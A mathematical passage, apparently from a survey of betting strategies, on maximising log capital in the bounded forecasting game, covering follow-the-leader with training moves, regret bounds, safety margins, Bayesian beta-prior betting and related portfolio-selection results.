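In this plain form, the rule can bankrupt the investor in the second round. Suppose the first move is 0.01. The capital factor $1+0.01\alpha$ rises with $\alpha$, so the best ratio so far is 1, the largest allowed. The investor therefore stakes all his capital in the second round, and loses it all if the move is −1.

In the running example of five heads and one tail, suppose the bettor bets nothing in round one because he has no record yet. He then stakes everything in rounds two and three and loses it all on the tail. The danger continues in later rounds, because staking everything can be the best ratio so far even after a heavy loss. For example, after nine moves of 1 and one of −0.8, he would again stake everything under this rule.

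Adachi and Takemura use the first 20 real moves as a starting record, which makes a one-sided record unlikely but still possible. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* derives essentially the same rule, called GRAPA, and limits the ratio to a fixed fraction of the allowed range. Kumon and colleagues instead start the record with their imaginary training moves.

### Training moves

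The simplest choice is one gain of 1 and one loss of 1. Together they add

$$\log(1+\alpha)+\log(1-\alpha) = \log(1-\alpha^2)$$

to the log capital that the investor maximises. This term is 0 at $\alpha=0$ and falls to minus infinity at both ends of the allowed range, so the maximum always lies inside. After a first move of 0.01, the best ratio is now about 0.005 instead of 1. Kumon and colleagues compare training moves to the imaginary observations that a Bayesian statistician can use to express a prior opinion.

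The complete procedure is short:

1. Write the training moves on the record.
2. Find the ratio that maximises the product of $1+\alpha x$ over every move $x$ on the record.
3. Bet that ratio.
4. Add the market's move to the record and return to step 2.

In coin tossing, step 2 can be solved exactly. With one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, the ratio is (heads − tails) / (tosses + 2), counting only the real tosses so far. The running example then goes as follows.

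| Round | Ratio bet | Move | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1/3 | +1 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 1/2 | −1 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 1/5 | +1 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 1/3 | +1 | 1.067 |
| 6 | 3/7 | +1 | 1.524 |

The tail arrives when the investor is betting most heavily, and he loses half his capital. He still finishes with 1.52. The hindsight capital is 4.29, so his regret is $\log 4.29 - \log 1.52 \approx 1.03$. Shtar'kov's strategy finished with 1.14 on these tosses, but it does better on six heads in a row, where it finishes with 17 and SOS with 9.1.

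For moves of other sizes, the investor has to solve step 2 numerically. On the moves 1, −0.5 and 0.2, he bets 0, 0.333 and 0.157 of his capital and ends with 0.86, while the hindsight capital is 1.26.

### What learning costs over 1,000 tosses

In round $n$, after $h$ heads, a further head multiplies the investor's capital by $2(h+1)/(n+1)$, and the same holds for tails. Multiplying these factors gives

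$$K_N = \frac{2^N\,h!\,t!}{(N+1)!}$$

after $h$ heads and $t$ tails. In coin tossing, the order of the tosses therefore makes no difference, even though the ratio changes from round to round. The table applies the formula to 1,000 tosses.

| Heads | Hindsight log capital | SOS log capital | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | −3.23 | 3.23 |
| 600 | 20.14 | 16.89 | 3.25 |
| 1,000 | 693.15 | 686.24 | 6.91 |

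With 600 heads, the investor turns 1 into about 22 million, roughly a twenty-sixth of what the hindsight ratio would have earned. With 500 heads there is no edge to find, but he keeps betting on whichever side is ahead and ends with 4 per cent of his starting money. The regret is about the same in both cases, but it matters far more to someone without an edge. In Adachi and Takemura's simulations, where each move depended on the one before but no constant ratio had a lasting advantage, SOS finished 300 rounds with an average log capital of −1.65.

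More training moves make the investor more cautious. With ten imaginary heads and ten imaginary tails, he keeps 14 per cent of his capital on the balanced record instead of 4 per cent, but he makes 1.21 on the running example instead of 1.52. If all 1,000 tosses are heads, his regret rises from 6.9 to about 43.

Even a single pair of training moves weighs heavily when the real moves are small. By the quadratic shortcut, the ratio in round $n$ is roughly

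$$\frac{s_{n-1}}{2+V_{n-1}},$$

where the 2 comes from the training moves. Suppose the market alternates between 0.1 and −0.05, a record on which the hindsight ratio is 1. Each pair of moves adds only 0.0125 to the squared variation, so the training moves count for as much as 320 real rounds. The investor bets about 0.22 after 20 rounds and 0.78 after 200. If he knows for certain that no move can exceed 0.1, he should rescale the game before he starts.

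### A margin of safety

With training moves of ±1, the ratio can come as close to 1 as the record pushes it. After 98 heads in a row it is 0.98, and the first tail takes 98 per cent of the investor's capital. Kumon and colleagues want a floor under every round. They choose a safety margin $\varepsilon_0$ between 0 and 1 and make the training moves slightly larger than any real move can be:

$$\pm\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon_0}.$$

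The ratio must keep capital positive on the training moves too, so it stays strictly between $-(1-\varepsilon_0)$ and $1-\varepsilon_0$. Every real move then leaves the investor with more than a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of his capital. With $\varepsilon_0=0.1$, the training moves are ±1.11 and the ratio stays below 0.9 in absolute value. The following proof also relies on this floor on capital.

### Proving that the regret is logarithmic

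Write $c = 1/(1-\varepsilon_0)$ for the size of the training moves, and

$$\Phi_n(\alpha) = \log(1-c^2\alpha^2) + \sum_{k=1}^n\log(1+\alpha x_k)$$

for the log capital of a constant ratio, training moves included. The investor's bet $\alpha_{n+1}$ is the ratio that maximises $\Phi_n$. His first bet is $\alpha_1=0$, and $\Phi_0(0)=0$.

When the investor sees the move $x_n$, he learns that $\alpha_{n+1}$ would have been a better constant ratio than $\alpha_n$. The size of the improvement is

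$$\Delta_n = \Phi_n(\alpha_{n+1}) - \Phi_n(\alpha_n) \ge 0.$$

His log gain in round $n$ is the difference between $\Phi_n$ and $\Phi_{n-1}$ at the ratio he bet:

$$\log(1+\alpha_nx_n) = \Phi_n(\alpha_n)-\Phi_{n-1}(\alpha_n) = \Phi_n(\alpha_{n+1})-\Phi_{n-1}(\alpha_n)-\Delta_n.$$

Adding up the rounds, the $\Phi$ terms cancel in pairs except for the last one, so that

$$\Phi_N(\alpha_{N+1}) - \log K_N = \sum_{n=1}^N\Delta_n.$$

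The investor's shortfall is exactly the sum of the one-round improvements. What remains is to show that each improvement is small.

Split $\Phi_n$ into $\Phi_{n-1}$ and the term for the newest move. Because $\alpha_n$ maximises $\Phi_{n-1}$, changing to $\alpha_{n+1}$ cannot raise that part. All of the improvement therefore has to come from the newest move:

$$\Delta_n \le \log\frac{1+\alpha_{n+1}x_n}{1+\alpha_nx_n}.$$

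Next comes the distance between the two ratios. The slope of $\Phi_{n-1}$ is zero at $\alpha_n$, and the slope of $\Phi_n$ is zero at $\alpha_{n+1}$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\alpha_{n+1}-\alpha_n = \frac{1}{W_n}\cdot\frac{x_n}{1+\alpha_{n+1}x_n}, \qquad W_n = \sum\frac{x^2}{(1+\alpha_nx)(1+\alpha_{n+1}x)},$$

where the sum runs over the training moves and the first $n-1$ real moves. The quantity $W_n$ grows with the record, so a new move shifts the ratio less and less. Kumon and colleagues prove that the shift tends to zero on every sequence of moves. Putting the shift into the bound gives

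$$\Delta_n \le \log\left(1+\frac{x_n^2}{(1+\alpha_nx_n)(1+\alpha_{n+1}x_n)\,W_n}\right).$$

Now the safety margin comes in. Both factors in front of $W_n$ are at least $\varepsilon_0$. The factors inside $W_n$ are at most 2, so $W_n$ is at least a quarter of $U_{n-1}$, where $U_n = 2c^2+V_n$ is the squared variation with the training moves included. Hence

$$\Delta_n \le \log\left(1+C\,\frac{x_n^2}{U_{n-1}}\right), \qquad C=\frac{4}{\varepsilon_0^2}.$$

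For $C\ge1$ and $a\ge0$, $\log(1+Ca)$ is at most $C\log(1+a)$. Since $U_n=U_{n-1}+x_n^2$, the bound becomes $C\log(U_n/U_{n-1})$. When the investor adds up the rounds, each $U_n$ cancels against the next one and leaves

$$\sum_{n=1}^N\Delta_n \le C\log\frac{U_N}{U_0} = \frac{4}{\varepsilon_0^2}\log\left(1+\frac{(1-\varepsilon_0)^2V_N}{2}\right).$$

The left side still compares the investor with a constant bettor who also plays the training moves. To remove these moves, let $\beta$ be the ratio between $-(1-\varepsilon_0)$ and $1-\varepsilon_0$ that is best on the real moves, and multiply it by $1-1/N$. Because log capital is concave in the ratio, this reduces log capital on the real moves by at most $1/N$ of its value, which is no more than $\log 2$. At the smaller ratio, the training moves reduce log capital by at most $\log N$. The regret against $\beta$ is therefore at most the bound above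 plus $\log(2N)$.

The squared variation cannot exceed $N$, so the regret grows no faster than $\log N$, and the regret per round tends to zero whatever the market does. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026), a paper on continuously running experiments, notes that a strategy is log-optimal if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Kumon and colleagues use the $\log N$ bound to prove a version of the law of large numbers.

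### From 400 down to one half

For $\varepsilon_0=0.1$ the constant $C$ is 400. After 1,000 moves of ±1, the bound on the sum of improvements is about 2,400, but no investor's log capital can exceed 693 after 1,000 rounds. Even if every move were +1, the bound could not guarantee a profit before about round 4,700. The actual regret on the balanced record above, with training moves of ±1, was 3.2.

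Part of the excess comes from two worst-case assumptions in the proof, that the newest move cuts capital to a tenth and that every earlier move doubled it. When the ratios are small, all of these factors are close to 1, and so is the constant.

Another part comes from the term the proof drops when it attributes the whole improvement to the newest move. The running example, with training moves of ±1, shows roughly how large that term is.

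| Round | Actual improvement $\Delta_n$ | Bound from the newest move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.470 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| 6 | 0.026 | 0.049 |
| Total | 0.625 | 1.099 |

The training moves, which count against the constant bettor, account for the remaining 0.409 of the 1.03 regret. The tail in round three accounts for more than two fifths of the improvements because it changes the best ratio most.

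Near its peak, $\Phi_n$ is almost a parabola, so a shift of $\alpha_{n+1}-\alpha_n$ gains about half of the curvature times the squared shift. The bound from the newest move is about twice that. Keeping the factor of one half, Kumon and colleagues arrive at the approximation

$$\log K_N \approx N\,D(g_N\,\|\,g_N^*) - \tfrac12\log[I_N].$$

The first term is the log capital of the best constant ratio, training moves included, by the identity from the previous section. In the second term, $[I_N]$ is the product over the rounds of the factor by which each new move increases the curvature of $\Phi$. When the ratios tend to zero, $\log [I_N]$ is close to $\log V_N$, so the investor loses about half the logarithm of the squared variation. For 1,000 coin tosses this approximation gives a loss of 3.45, while the exact loss is 3.23 for 500 heads and 3.25 for 600.

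It is a poor guide for 1,000 heads in a row, where the improvements sum to only 0.39 and the training moves cause the other 6.52 of the regret.

Kumon and colleagues call their approximation "extremely accurate in practice". A later summary by Kumon (2023), in *最適ポートフォリオ資産取引戦略*, supports this for Japanese shares. With one share, the formula gives $0.05-0.31=-0.26$, and the actual log capital was −0.27. With five shares, it gives 1.01, and the actual figure was 1.00.

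The investor should therefore plan with the half logarithm and treat the constant of 400 as a device for proving limits.

### What the margin costs

The logarithmic bound compares the investor only with constant ratios inside the narrower range. If the best ratio lies outside it, his regret against the full range grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The worst case is a market that plays +1 every time. A ratio of 1 then gains $\log2\approx0.693$ per round, while an investor with $\varepsilon_0=0.1$ gains less than $\log1.9\approx0.642$, so he falls behind by at least 0.051 of log capital per round. After 100 rounds, SOS with training moves of ±1 has about 155 times the capital of SOS with the margin.

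A smaller margin reduces this loss but raises the constant in the proof. The last column of the table uses the earlier record of 100 moves of 0.1 and 100 of −0.05, for which the hindsight capital is 82.

| Margin $\varepsilon_0$ | Limit on the ratio | Constant $4/\varepsilon_0^2$ | Log capital lost per round if every move is +1 | Capital at the limit, small-move record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.288 | 10 |
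| 0.1 | 0.9 | 400 | 0.051 | 55 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 40,000 | 0.005 | 79 |

Statisticians who test hypotheses by betting often accept the first row. Chen and Wang (2025) point out in *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* that many papers in this field keep the ratio between −1/2 and 1/2, because the logarithm's slope grows without bound as a factor approaches zero. They consider this too cautious when moves are small, and they allow the full range by adding a penalty of $-\log(1-\alpha)-\log(1+\alpha)$. This is the function that training moves of ±1 add, with its sign reversed because Chen and Wang minimise losses.

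Unlike SOS, their method replaces the log gain from each past real move with a straight line through the ratio actually bet, so a program needs to store only the running sum of the slopes. Because straight lines have no curvature, the resulting ratio for small bets is proportional to that sum and, unlike the SOS ratio, does not shrink as the squared variation grows.

The margin does not reduce capital in the long run if the best ratio is well inside the range, as with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. But it reduces winnings in every round for someone who bets on many small moves in the same direction.

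### Following the leader

Researchers in online learning, who study repeated decisions against an unpredictable opponent, call this kind of rule follow-the-leader. The player always makes the decision with the smallest total loss so far. SOS is follow-the-leader with the loss $-\log(1+\alpha x)$.

The rule is unsafe in general. *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (2023) explains that an opponent can drive the player from one extreme decision to another. This can happen in a version of the betting game without compounding, where the investor stakes a flat amount between −1 and 1 each round. Suppose the market plays 0.5, −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on. The sum of the moves switches between 0.5 and −0.5, so the best stake so far is always a full stake on the side that has just won. The market then moves the other way, and the investor loses 1 in every round after the first.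 No constant stake would have made or lost more than 0.5 in total.

The same market causes much smaller losses when the investor maximises the logarithm of capital and the training moves are ±1. He is on the wrong side just as often, but in round $n$ he bets only about $0.5/n$ of his capital. His total loss in log capital over $N$ rounds is about half the logarithm of $N$, or a little over 3 after 1,000 rounds.

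The curvature of the logarithmic loss helps keep the bettor's ratio stable. The second derivative of $-\log(1+\alpha x)$ in $\alpha$ is the square of the first, so a move that shifts the ratio strongly also makes it harder to shift later. Huang, Lattimore and colleagues (2017) write in *Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction* that follow-the-leader is known to perform well on losses that are convex and positively curved. Here it has trouble only at the edge of the range, where the loss becomes infinite.

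Adding a penalty that steadies the decisions turns the rule into follow-the-regularised-leader, and training moves are one such penalty. The standard analysis also resembles the proof above. According to the survey *An Introduction To Regret Minimization In Algorithmic Trading* (2021), that analysis bounds the regret by comparing each round's bet with the next round's bet on the same outcome.

### The open problem of 2020

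The margin in the proof raises the question of whether SOS also has logarithmic regret with training moves of exactly ±1. The same question came up in information theorist Thomas Cover's portfolio selection problem, in which an investor divides capital among $d$ assets each day and competes with the best constant division.

With two assets, portfolio selection is equivalent to the bounded forecasting game. If a share $(1+\alpha)/2$ of capital is in the first asset, and the day's two returns are scaled to $(1+x)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, then capital changes by the factor $(1+\alpha x)/2$. The factor of $1/2$ is the same for every portfolio, so it cancels from the regret. A training move of ±1 corresponds to a day on which one asset becomes worthless.

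Van Erven, van der Hoeven and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problem*, asked about this rule for $d$ assets, known as the regularised leader, which adds one imaginary day per asset, when only that asset keeps any value. Agarwal and Hazan had proposed the regularised leader in 2005. Cover's method has the best possible order of regret, $d\log N$, but is very slow to compute. The regularised leader needs only Newton's method, and van Erven and colleagues hoped that it would match Cover's regret without any restriction on returns.

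They could prove this in special cases. If only one asset keeps its value each day (with two assets, this is coin tossing), the rule coincides with a version of Cover's method. If returns take only $k$ different values, the regret is of order $k\log N$. In general they had a regret bound of order $d(\log N)^{d+1}$.

The answer came two years later and was no. Zimmert, Agarwal and Kale (2022), in *Pushing the Efficiency-Regret Pareto Frontier for Online Learning of Portfolios*, constructed a market that forces a regret of order at least

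$$2^d\,\log N\,\log\log N$$

once $N$ is large enough. Their market first steers the investor towards a portfolio that almost abandons some of the assets. It does this with moves of size about $1/\sqrt N$, which shift his bets but add almost nothing to the curvature that would hold them in place. Once he is there, the market gives returns only to the assets he has almost abandoned. It repeats this at several distances from the edge, and then for the next group of assets, until it has used all $2^d-2$ possible groups.

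The factor $2^d$ makes the result worse for large portfolios. For a single bet, $d$ is 2, and their theorem gives a regret of order at least $\log N\log\log N$. They credit Agarwal and Hazan with an upper bound of order $(\log N)^2$. So SOS without a margin does not have logarithmic regret on every sequence, and a proof that covers all markets cannot simply drop the margin. The practical loss for one bet looks small, since $\log\log N$ stays below 3 for up to 500 million rounds. To cause that loss, someone who knows the investor's rule would have to choose the market's moves in response to it.

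Jézéquel, Ostrovskii and Gaillard (2022), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection*, fix the rule by adding a second penalty, the logarithm of the determinant of the curvature, which discourages the portfolios near the edges that the market exploits. This reduces the regret to order $d\log(N+d)$. The work per round is of order $d^2N$, compared with $d^4N^{14}$ for the fastest version of Cover's method with a proven guarantee. They also cite a lower bound on the regret of any strategy, which for two assets is about $\tfrac12\log(\pi N/2)$. After 1,000 rounds, even an ideal rule therefore has a regret of about 3.7 on some sequence.

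### Computing the bet

SOS has to go through the whole record again before every bet. This is no obstacle for one item and a few thousand rounds. Over 1,500 rounds, taking one Newton step per bet requires computing about a million terms in all.

The computation grows when the investor needs many copies of the strategy. To estimate an unknown mean, *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* runs a separate bet against each candidate value. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 observations, even one Newton step per bet requires computing 50 billion terms. The paper reports excellent results for GRAPA but finds that it can be "prohibitively slow", and it offers a faster approximation. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), which tests the order of models on a leaderboard, includes a bet that approximates GRAPA instead of solving for the best past ratio in every round.

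## Rules with a closed formula: the past average and Bayesian updating

An investor can avoid the numerical maximisation if a formula gives the next bet directly. Kumon and Takemura found such a formula for moves of any size between −1 and 1. For coin tossing at any ticket price, Kumon and colleagues use a Bayesian formula, one version of which gives the same bets as SOS.

### Betting a fraction of the average move

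In coin tossing the quadratic shortcut $s_N/V_N$ equals the average move, $\bar x_N = s_N/N$, because every squared move is 1. Kumon and Takemura use the average for moves of any size. They take the average of the moves seen so far and scale it down:

$$\alpha_n = c\,\bar x_{n-1}, \qquad 0 < c \le \tfrac12,$$

with $\bar x_0 = 0$. The investor has to remember only the round number, the running average and his capital, whereas SOS needs every past move. With $c=\tfrac12$ the running example goes as follows.

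| Round | Average so far | Ratio bet | Move | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | +1 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.500 | −1 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.167 | +1 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | +1 | 1.094 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.300 | +1 | 1.422 |

SOS makes 1.52 on these tosses, whatever their order. But here the investor ends with 0.95 if the tail comes first and 2.53 if it comes last.

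The average never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so with $c \le \tfrac12$ he never stakes more than half his capital. With $c=1$ he would have staked everything after the first head and lost it all in round three.

### Proof that the capital grows

Kumon and Takemura prove that on every sequence of moves

$$\log K_n \ge \frac c2\left(n\bar x_n^2-\log n\right)-\frac{3c}{2}.$$

The proof starts from the inequality $\log(1+t)\ge t-t^2$, which holds for $t$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. Put $t=c\bar x_{k-1}x_k$ for round $k$. Since $x_k^2\le1$ and the first bet is 0,

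$$\log K_n \ge c\sum_{k=2}^n\bar x_{k-1}x_k - c^2\sum_{k=2}^n\bar x_{k-1}^2.$$

The first sum needs a lower bound. Expanding $s_k^2=(s_{k-1}+x_k)^2$ gives an identity that Horikoshi and Takemura (2007), in *Implications of contrarian and one-sided strategies for the fair-coin game*, use to shorten the original argument:

$$s_{k-1}x_k = \tfrac12\left(s_k^2-s_{k-1}^2-x_k^2\right).$$

Divide it by $k-1$ and add up the rounds from 2 to $n$. Four kinds of term appear inside the bracket:

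- For $k$ between 2 and $n-1$, the square $s_k^2$ comes in once with the factor $1/(k-1)$ and once with $-1/k$. What remains is $s_k^2/(k(k-1))$, which is at least $\bar x_k^2$.
- The last square contributes $s_n^2/(n-1)$, which is at least $n\bar x_n^2+\bar x_n^2$.
- The first square contributes $-x_1^2$, which is at least −1.
- The terms $-x_k^2/(k-1)$ add up to at least $-1-\log n$.

Write $A=\bar x_1^2+\cdots+\bar x_n^2$. The terms above contain all of $A$ except $\bar x_1^2$, which is at most 1, so

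$$\sum_{k=2}^n\bar x_{k-1}x_k \ge \tfrac12\left(n\bar x_n^2 + A - 3 - \log n\right).$$

Substituting this into the bound on log capital gives the claimed expression plus $c(\tfrac12-c)A$. The extra term is nonnegative when $c\le\tfrac12$, which completes the proof.

The bound is positive when $n\bar x_n^2$ exceeds $\log n+3$, whatever the value of $c$. After 1,000 rounds, this means an average of about 0.1 in either direction, such as 550 heads and 450 tails. The capital is unbounded if the size of the average exceeds $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ by a fixed factor greater than 1 infinitely often. The value of $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ is 0.083 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0037 after a million.

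### What the factor c costs

For a coin with $p=0.6$, the average move approaches 0.2, so the betting ratio of an investor with $c=\tfrac12$ approaches 0.1. This is half the Kelly bet and gives about three quarters of the growth. On 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, his log capital averages about 13.7 over the possible orders, compared with 16.9 for SOS, though the proof guarantees him only 7.5.

Smaller bets also lose less when there is no edge. If heads and tails alternate for 1,000 tosses, a bettor who makes these smaller bets keeps 10 per cent of his capital, while SOS keeps 4 per cent. The bound guarantees him 8.4 per cent, so it is nearly exact on this sequence.

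Kumon and Takemura restrict $c$ only to make the proof convenient, but some protection in the early rounds is necessary. Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning*, get it by dividing the sum of past moves by $n$ instead of $n-1$:

$$\alpha_n=\frac{s_{n-1}}{n}.$$

This ratio comes from an estimator that Krichevsky and Trofimov published in 1981. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) lists it as a short algorithm with no parameter to set. On the running example it gives a capital of 1.31. On any moves between −1 and 1, Orabona and Pál show that

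$$K_n\ge\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}\,\exp\!\left(n\,D\!\left(\tfrac{1+\bar x_n}{2}\,\Big\|\,\tfrac12\right)\right) \ge \frac{e^{n\bar x_n^2/2}}{2\sqrt n}.$$

In logarithms, the last expression is $\tfrac12(n\bar x_n^2-\log n)-\log 2$. This is Kumon and Takemura's bound with $c=1$ and a better constant.

Moves of intermediate size do not weaken the guarantee because $\log(1+\alpha x)$ is concave in $x$. For example, a move of 0.2 changes log capital by at least 0.6 times the change from a head plus 0.4 times the change from a tail.

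### An investor who may only buy

Some investors cannot sell tickets, so their ratio cannot be negative. They can use the ratio $c\,\bar x^+_{n-1}$, where $\bar x^+$ is the past average if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the market plays −1 throughout, such an investor never bets and keeps the starting capital.

Kumon and Takemura prove that this buyer's capital has no upper limit if the average keeps rising above $\sqrt{3/2}\approx1.22$ times $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ by a fixed factor. They reach the extra 1.22 by splitting the game into blocks of positive and negative averages and adding up the losses. The shorter proof above does not need it. Writing $s^+$ for the positive part of $s$, replace the identity by

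$$s^+_{k-1}x_k \ge \tfrac12\left((s^+_k)^2-(s^+_{k-1})^2-x_k^2\right).$$

This holds because the slope of $(s^+)^2$ is $2s^+$, which never increases at a rate above 2. The other steps are unchanged, so the buyer has the same lower bound with $\bar x_n^+$ in place of $\bar x_n$.

### The Bayesian rule for coin tossing

Now suppose that a ticket costs $\rho$ and pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails. An investor who believes the next toss lands heads with probability $\hat p$ should bet the Kelly ratio $(\hat p-\rho)/(\rho(1-\rho))$. In their paper on coin tossing, Kumon and colleagues obtain $\hat p$ by Bayesian updating. The investor starts with a beta distribution over the unknown probability of heads. This is a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which act as imaginary heads and tails. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails his prediction is

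$$\hat p = \frac{a+h}{a+b+h+t}.$$

If $a=b=1$, the prior is flat, so every probability is equally plausible at the start. Setting $a=b=\tfrac12$ gives the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator.

His first prediction is $a/(a+b)$, so he does not bet in the first round if he chooses $a$ and $b$ to make this equal to the price. For the website that claims a click rate of 3 per cent, he can choose $a=3$ and $b=97$. With a flat prior, he instead gives the first visitor a 50 per cent chance of clicking. The table shows what this costs him over 1,000 visitors.

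| Prior | Share of capital spent on the first ticket | Capital after 50 clicks | Capital after 30 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=1$ | 48% | 5.4 | 0.014 |
| $a=3,\ b=97$ | 0 | 47 | 0.29 |
| Best constant ratio in hindsight | – | 314 | 1 |

### Capital as a ratio of two probabilities

The order of the clicks makes no difference to these figures. In each round the Kelly bet multiplies capital by the probability the investor gave to the outcome, given the past, divided by its price. Kumon and colleagues prove by induction that capital after $n$ rounds is therefore the probability $Q$ that he gave to the whole sequence, divided by the one that the price implies:

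$$K_n=\frac{Q(x_1,\ldots,x_n)}{\rho^h(1-\rho)^t}.$$

For one round this is the factor just given. If it holds after $n-1$ rounds, round $n$ multiplies the numerator by $Q(x_n\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{n-1})$, which turns it into the probability of the longer sequence, and multiplies the denominator by the price of the outcome. So the formula holds after $n$ rounds too. For a beta prior the numerator is

$$Q=\frac{a(a+1)\cdots(a+h-1)\;\times\; b(b+1)\cdots(b+t-1)}{(a+b)(a+b+1)\cdots(a+b+n-1)},$$

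which depends only on the two counts. An auditor can therefore check the final capital without redoing a single bet.

Any strategy that starts with capital 1 and never goes into debt also corresponds to a belief. Multiplying the capital it would reach on each sequence by the sequence's probability under the ticket price gives probabilities that add up to 1, and the investor bets as if he held that belief. In even-money coin tossing, the past-average rule with $c=\tfrac12$ predicts a probability halfway between one half and the observed share of heads. The prediction stays halfway however long the record becomes, so the investor never bets more than half Kelly.

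### A divergence minus half a logarithm

With a flat prior the numerator is $h!\,t!/(n+1)!$. Stirling's formula, $\log n!\approx(n+\tfrac12)\log n-n+\tfrac12\log 2\pi$, turns it into

$$\log\frac{h!\,t!}{n!}\approx h\log\frac hn+t\log\frac tn+\frac12\log\frac{2\pi ht}{n}.$$

Write $f=h/n$ for the share of heads. Subtracting $\log(n+1)$ and the logarithm of the sequence's price leaves

$$\log K_n\approx n\,D(f\,\|\,\rho)-\tfrac12\log n+\tfrac12\log\bigl(2\pi f(1-f)\bigr).$$

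The first term is the log capital of the best constant ratio in hindsight. For 600 heads in 1,000 tosses at even money, the formula gives $20.14-3.45+0.21$, or about 16.9. The formula works only when there are a reasonable number of both heads and tails.

Any other beta prior adds the logarithm of its density at $f$ to the log capital, so an investor does better when the prior puts more weight on the share that occurs. With $a=b=\tfrac12$, this term cancels the regret's dependence on $f$, and the regret is about $\tfrac12\log(\pi n/2)$ for every share not close to 0 or 1. After 1,000 tosses that is 3.7, about the same as the lower bound for any strategy. If all the tosses are heads, the regret is 4.0, compared with 6.9 for the flat prior.

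Kumon and colleagues also compare the rule with an investor who knows in advance how many heads will come. He bets as if drawing balls from an urn without putting them back, so each head makes him expect fewer heads later. On five heads and one tail he ends with $64/6\approx10.7$. After $n$ rounds, the flat-prior investor always has exactly $1/(n+1)$ of the informed investor's capital, so the ratio between them grows only linearly with $n$.

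When the price is right and the tosses are random, the divergence term stays small and the $-\tfrac12\log n$ term outweighs it. Wang, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies*, prove that capital then tends to zero with probability one, for bounded outcomes as well as coins, unless the outcome never varies. Their result covers mixtures, SOS, and bets proportional to the past average. Capital goes to zero whenever the sum of the squared betting ratios is infinite. Under these rules the ratio in round $n$ is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, so its square is of order $1/n$ and the sum is infinite.

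### Why the flat prior gives the bets of SOS

At even money the ratio for moves of +1 and −1 is $2\hat p-1$. With a flat prior and $n-1$ tosses so far,

$$2\hat p-1=\frac{2(h+1)}{n+1}-1=\frac{h-t}{n+1}.$$

This is the SOS ratio with training moves of +1 and −1. The capital is also the same. The flat prior gives the sequence probability $h!\,t!/(n+1)!$, and dividing this by the sequence's price, $2^{-n}$, gives the SOS formula $2^n\,h!\,t!/(n+1)!$, which is again 1.52 on the running example.

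The bets coincide because the training moves of Kumon and colleagues act as one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. The best ratio on the enlarged record is the Kelly bet for its share of heads, $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$, which is also the probability of heads under the flat prior. The bets agree at any ticket price $\rho$ if the training moves are the two possible moves, $1-\rho$ and $-\rho$.

It fails for moves of other sizes. The natural extension of the flat prior is to bet $s_{n-1}/(n+1)$, a rule from a family that Orabona and Pál analyse. On the moves 1, −0.5 and 0.2, this rule's third bet is 0.125 of capital and SOS's is 0.157.

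### Choosing the prior

Kumon and colleagues tried several priors at even money on two records of 500 rounds. For the Nikkei 225 share index from January 2000, a head means that the index opened higher than the day before, which happened on 221 days. For the decimals of π, a head is a digit from 5 to 9, of which there were 239. The table gives the final log capital. (The bets are on the direction of the index alone, so the results are not profits on a shareholding.)

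| Imaginary heads and tails | Nikkei, both sides | Nikkei, buying only | Nikkei, selling only | π, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.48 | −1.71 | 2.19 | −2.40 |
| 100 and 100 | 1.78 | −0.16 | 1.94 | −0.28 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

The buyer and the seller never bet in the same round, so their log capitals add up to the log capital of an investor who both buys and sells. The tighter priors did better because both shares of heads were close to one half. Nobody could have known in January 2000 which prior would do best, and Kumon and colleagues consider it difficult to choose the best one.

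An investor with a flat prior is slow to profit from a very small edge. Suppose 51 per cent of tosses are heads, bets are at even money, and he wants to multiply his capital by 100. If he knew the share of heads in advance, he would need about 23,000 tosses. By the approximation above, he needs about 49,000 with the flat prior and about 36,000 with a prior of 100 imaginary heads and 100 imaginary tails. But this tighter prior does worse when the edge is large. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, it gives a log capital of 15.9, compared with 16.9 for the flat prior.

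Orabona (2026), in *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs*, proves that as the target rises and the edge shrinks together, any fixed beta prior can need arbitrarily many times more rounds than the best priors. The best priors put much more of their weight very close to a bet of zero, and using them requires the mixture strategies of the next section.

### Where a formula is enough

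If only two outcomes are possible and the edge is not tiny, the Bayesian rule is enough, since maximising over the record would produce the same bets. This includes bets on a share if each round ends when the price has moved by a step of fixed size. For steps up or down by the factor $1+\delta$, Takeuchi, Takemura and Kumon (2009), in *New procedures for testing whether stock price processes are martingales*, give the fair price of a ticket on a rise as $1/(2+\delta)$, or 0.4975 for steps of 1 per cent, and apply the Bayesian rule directly.

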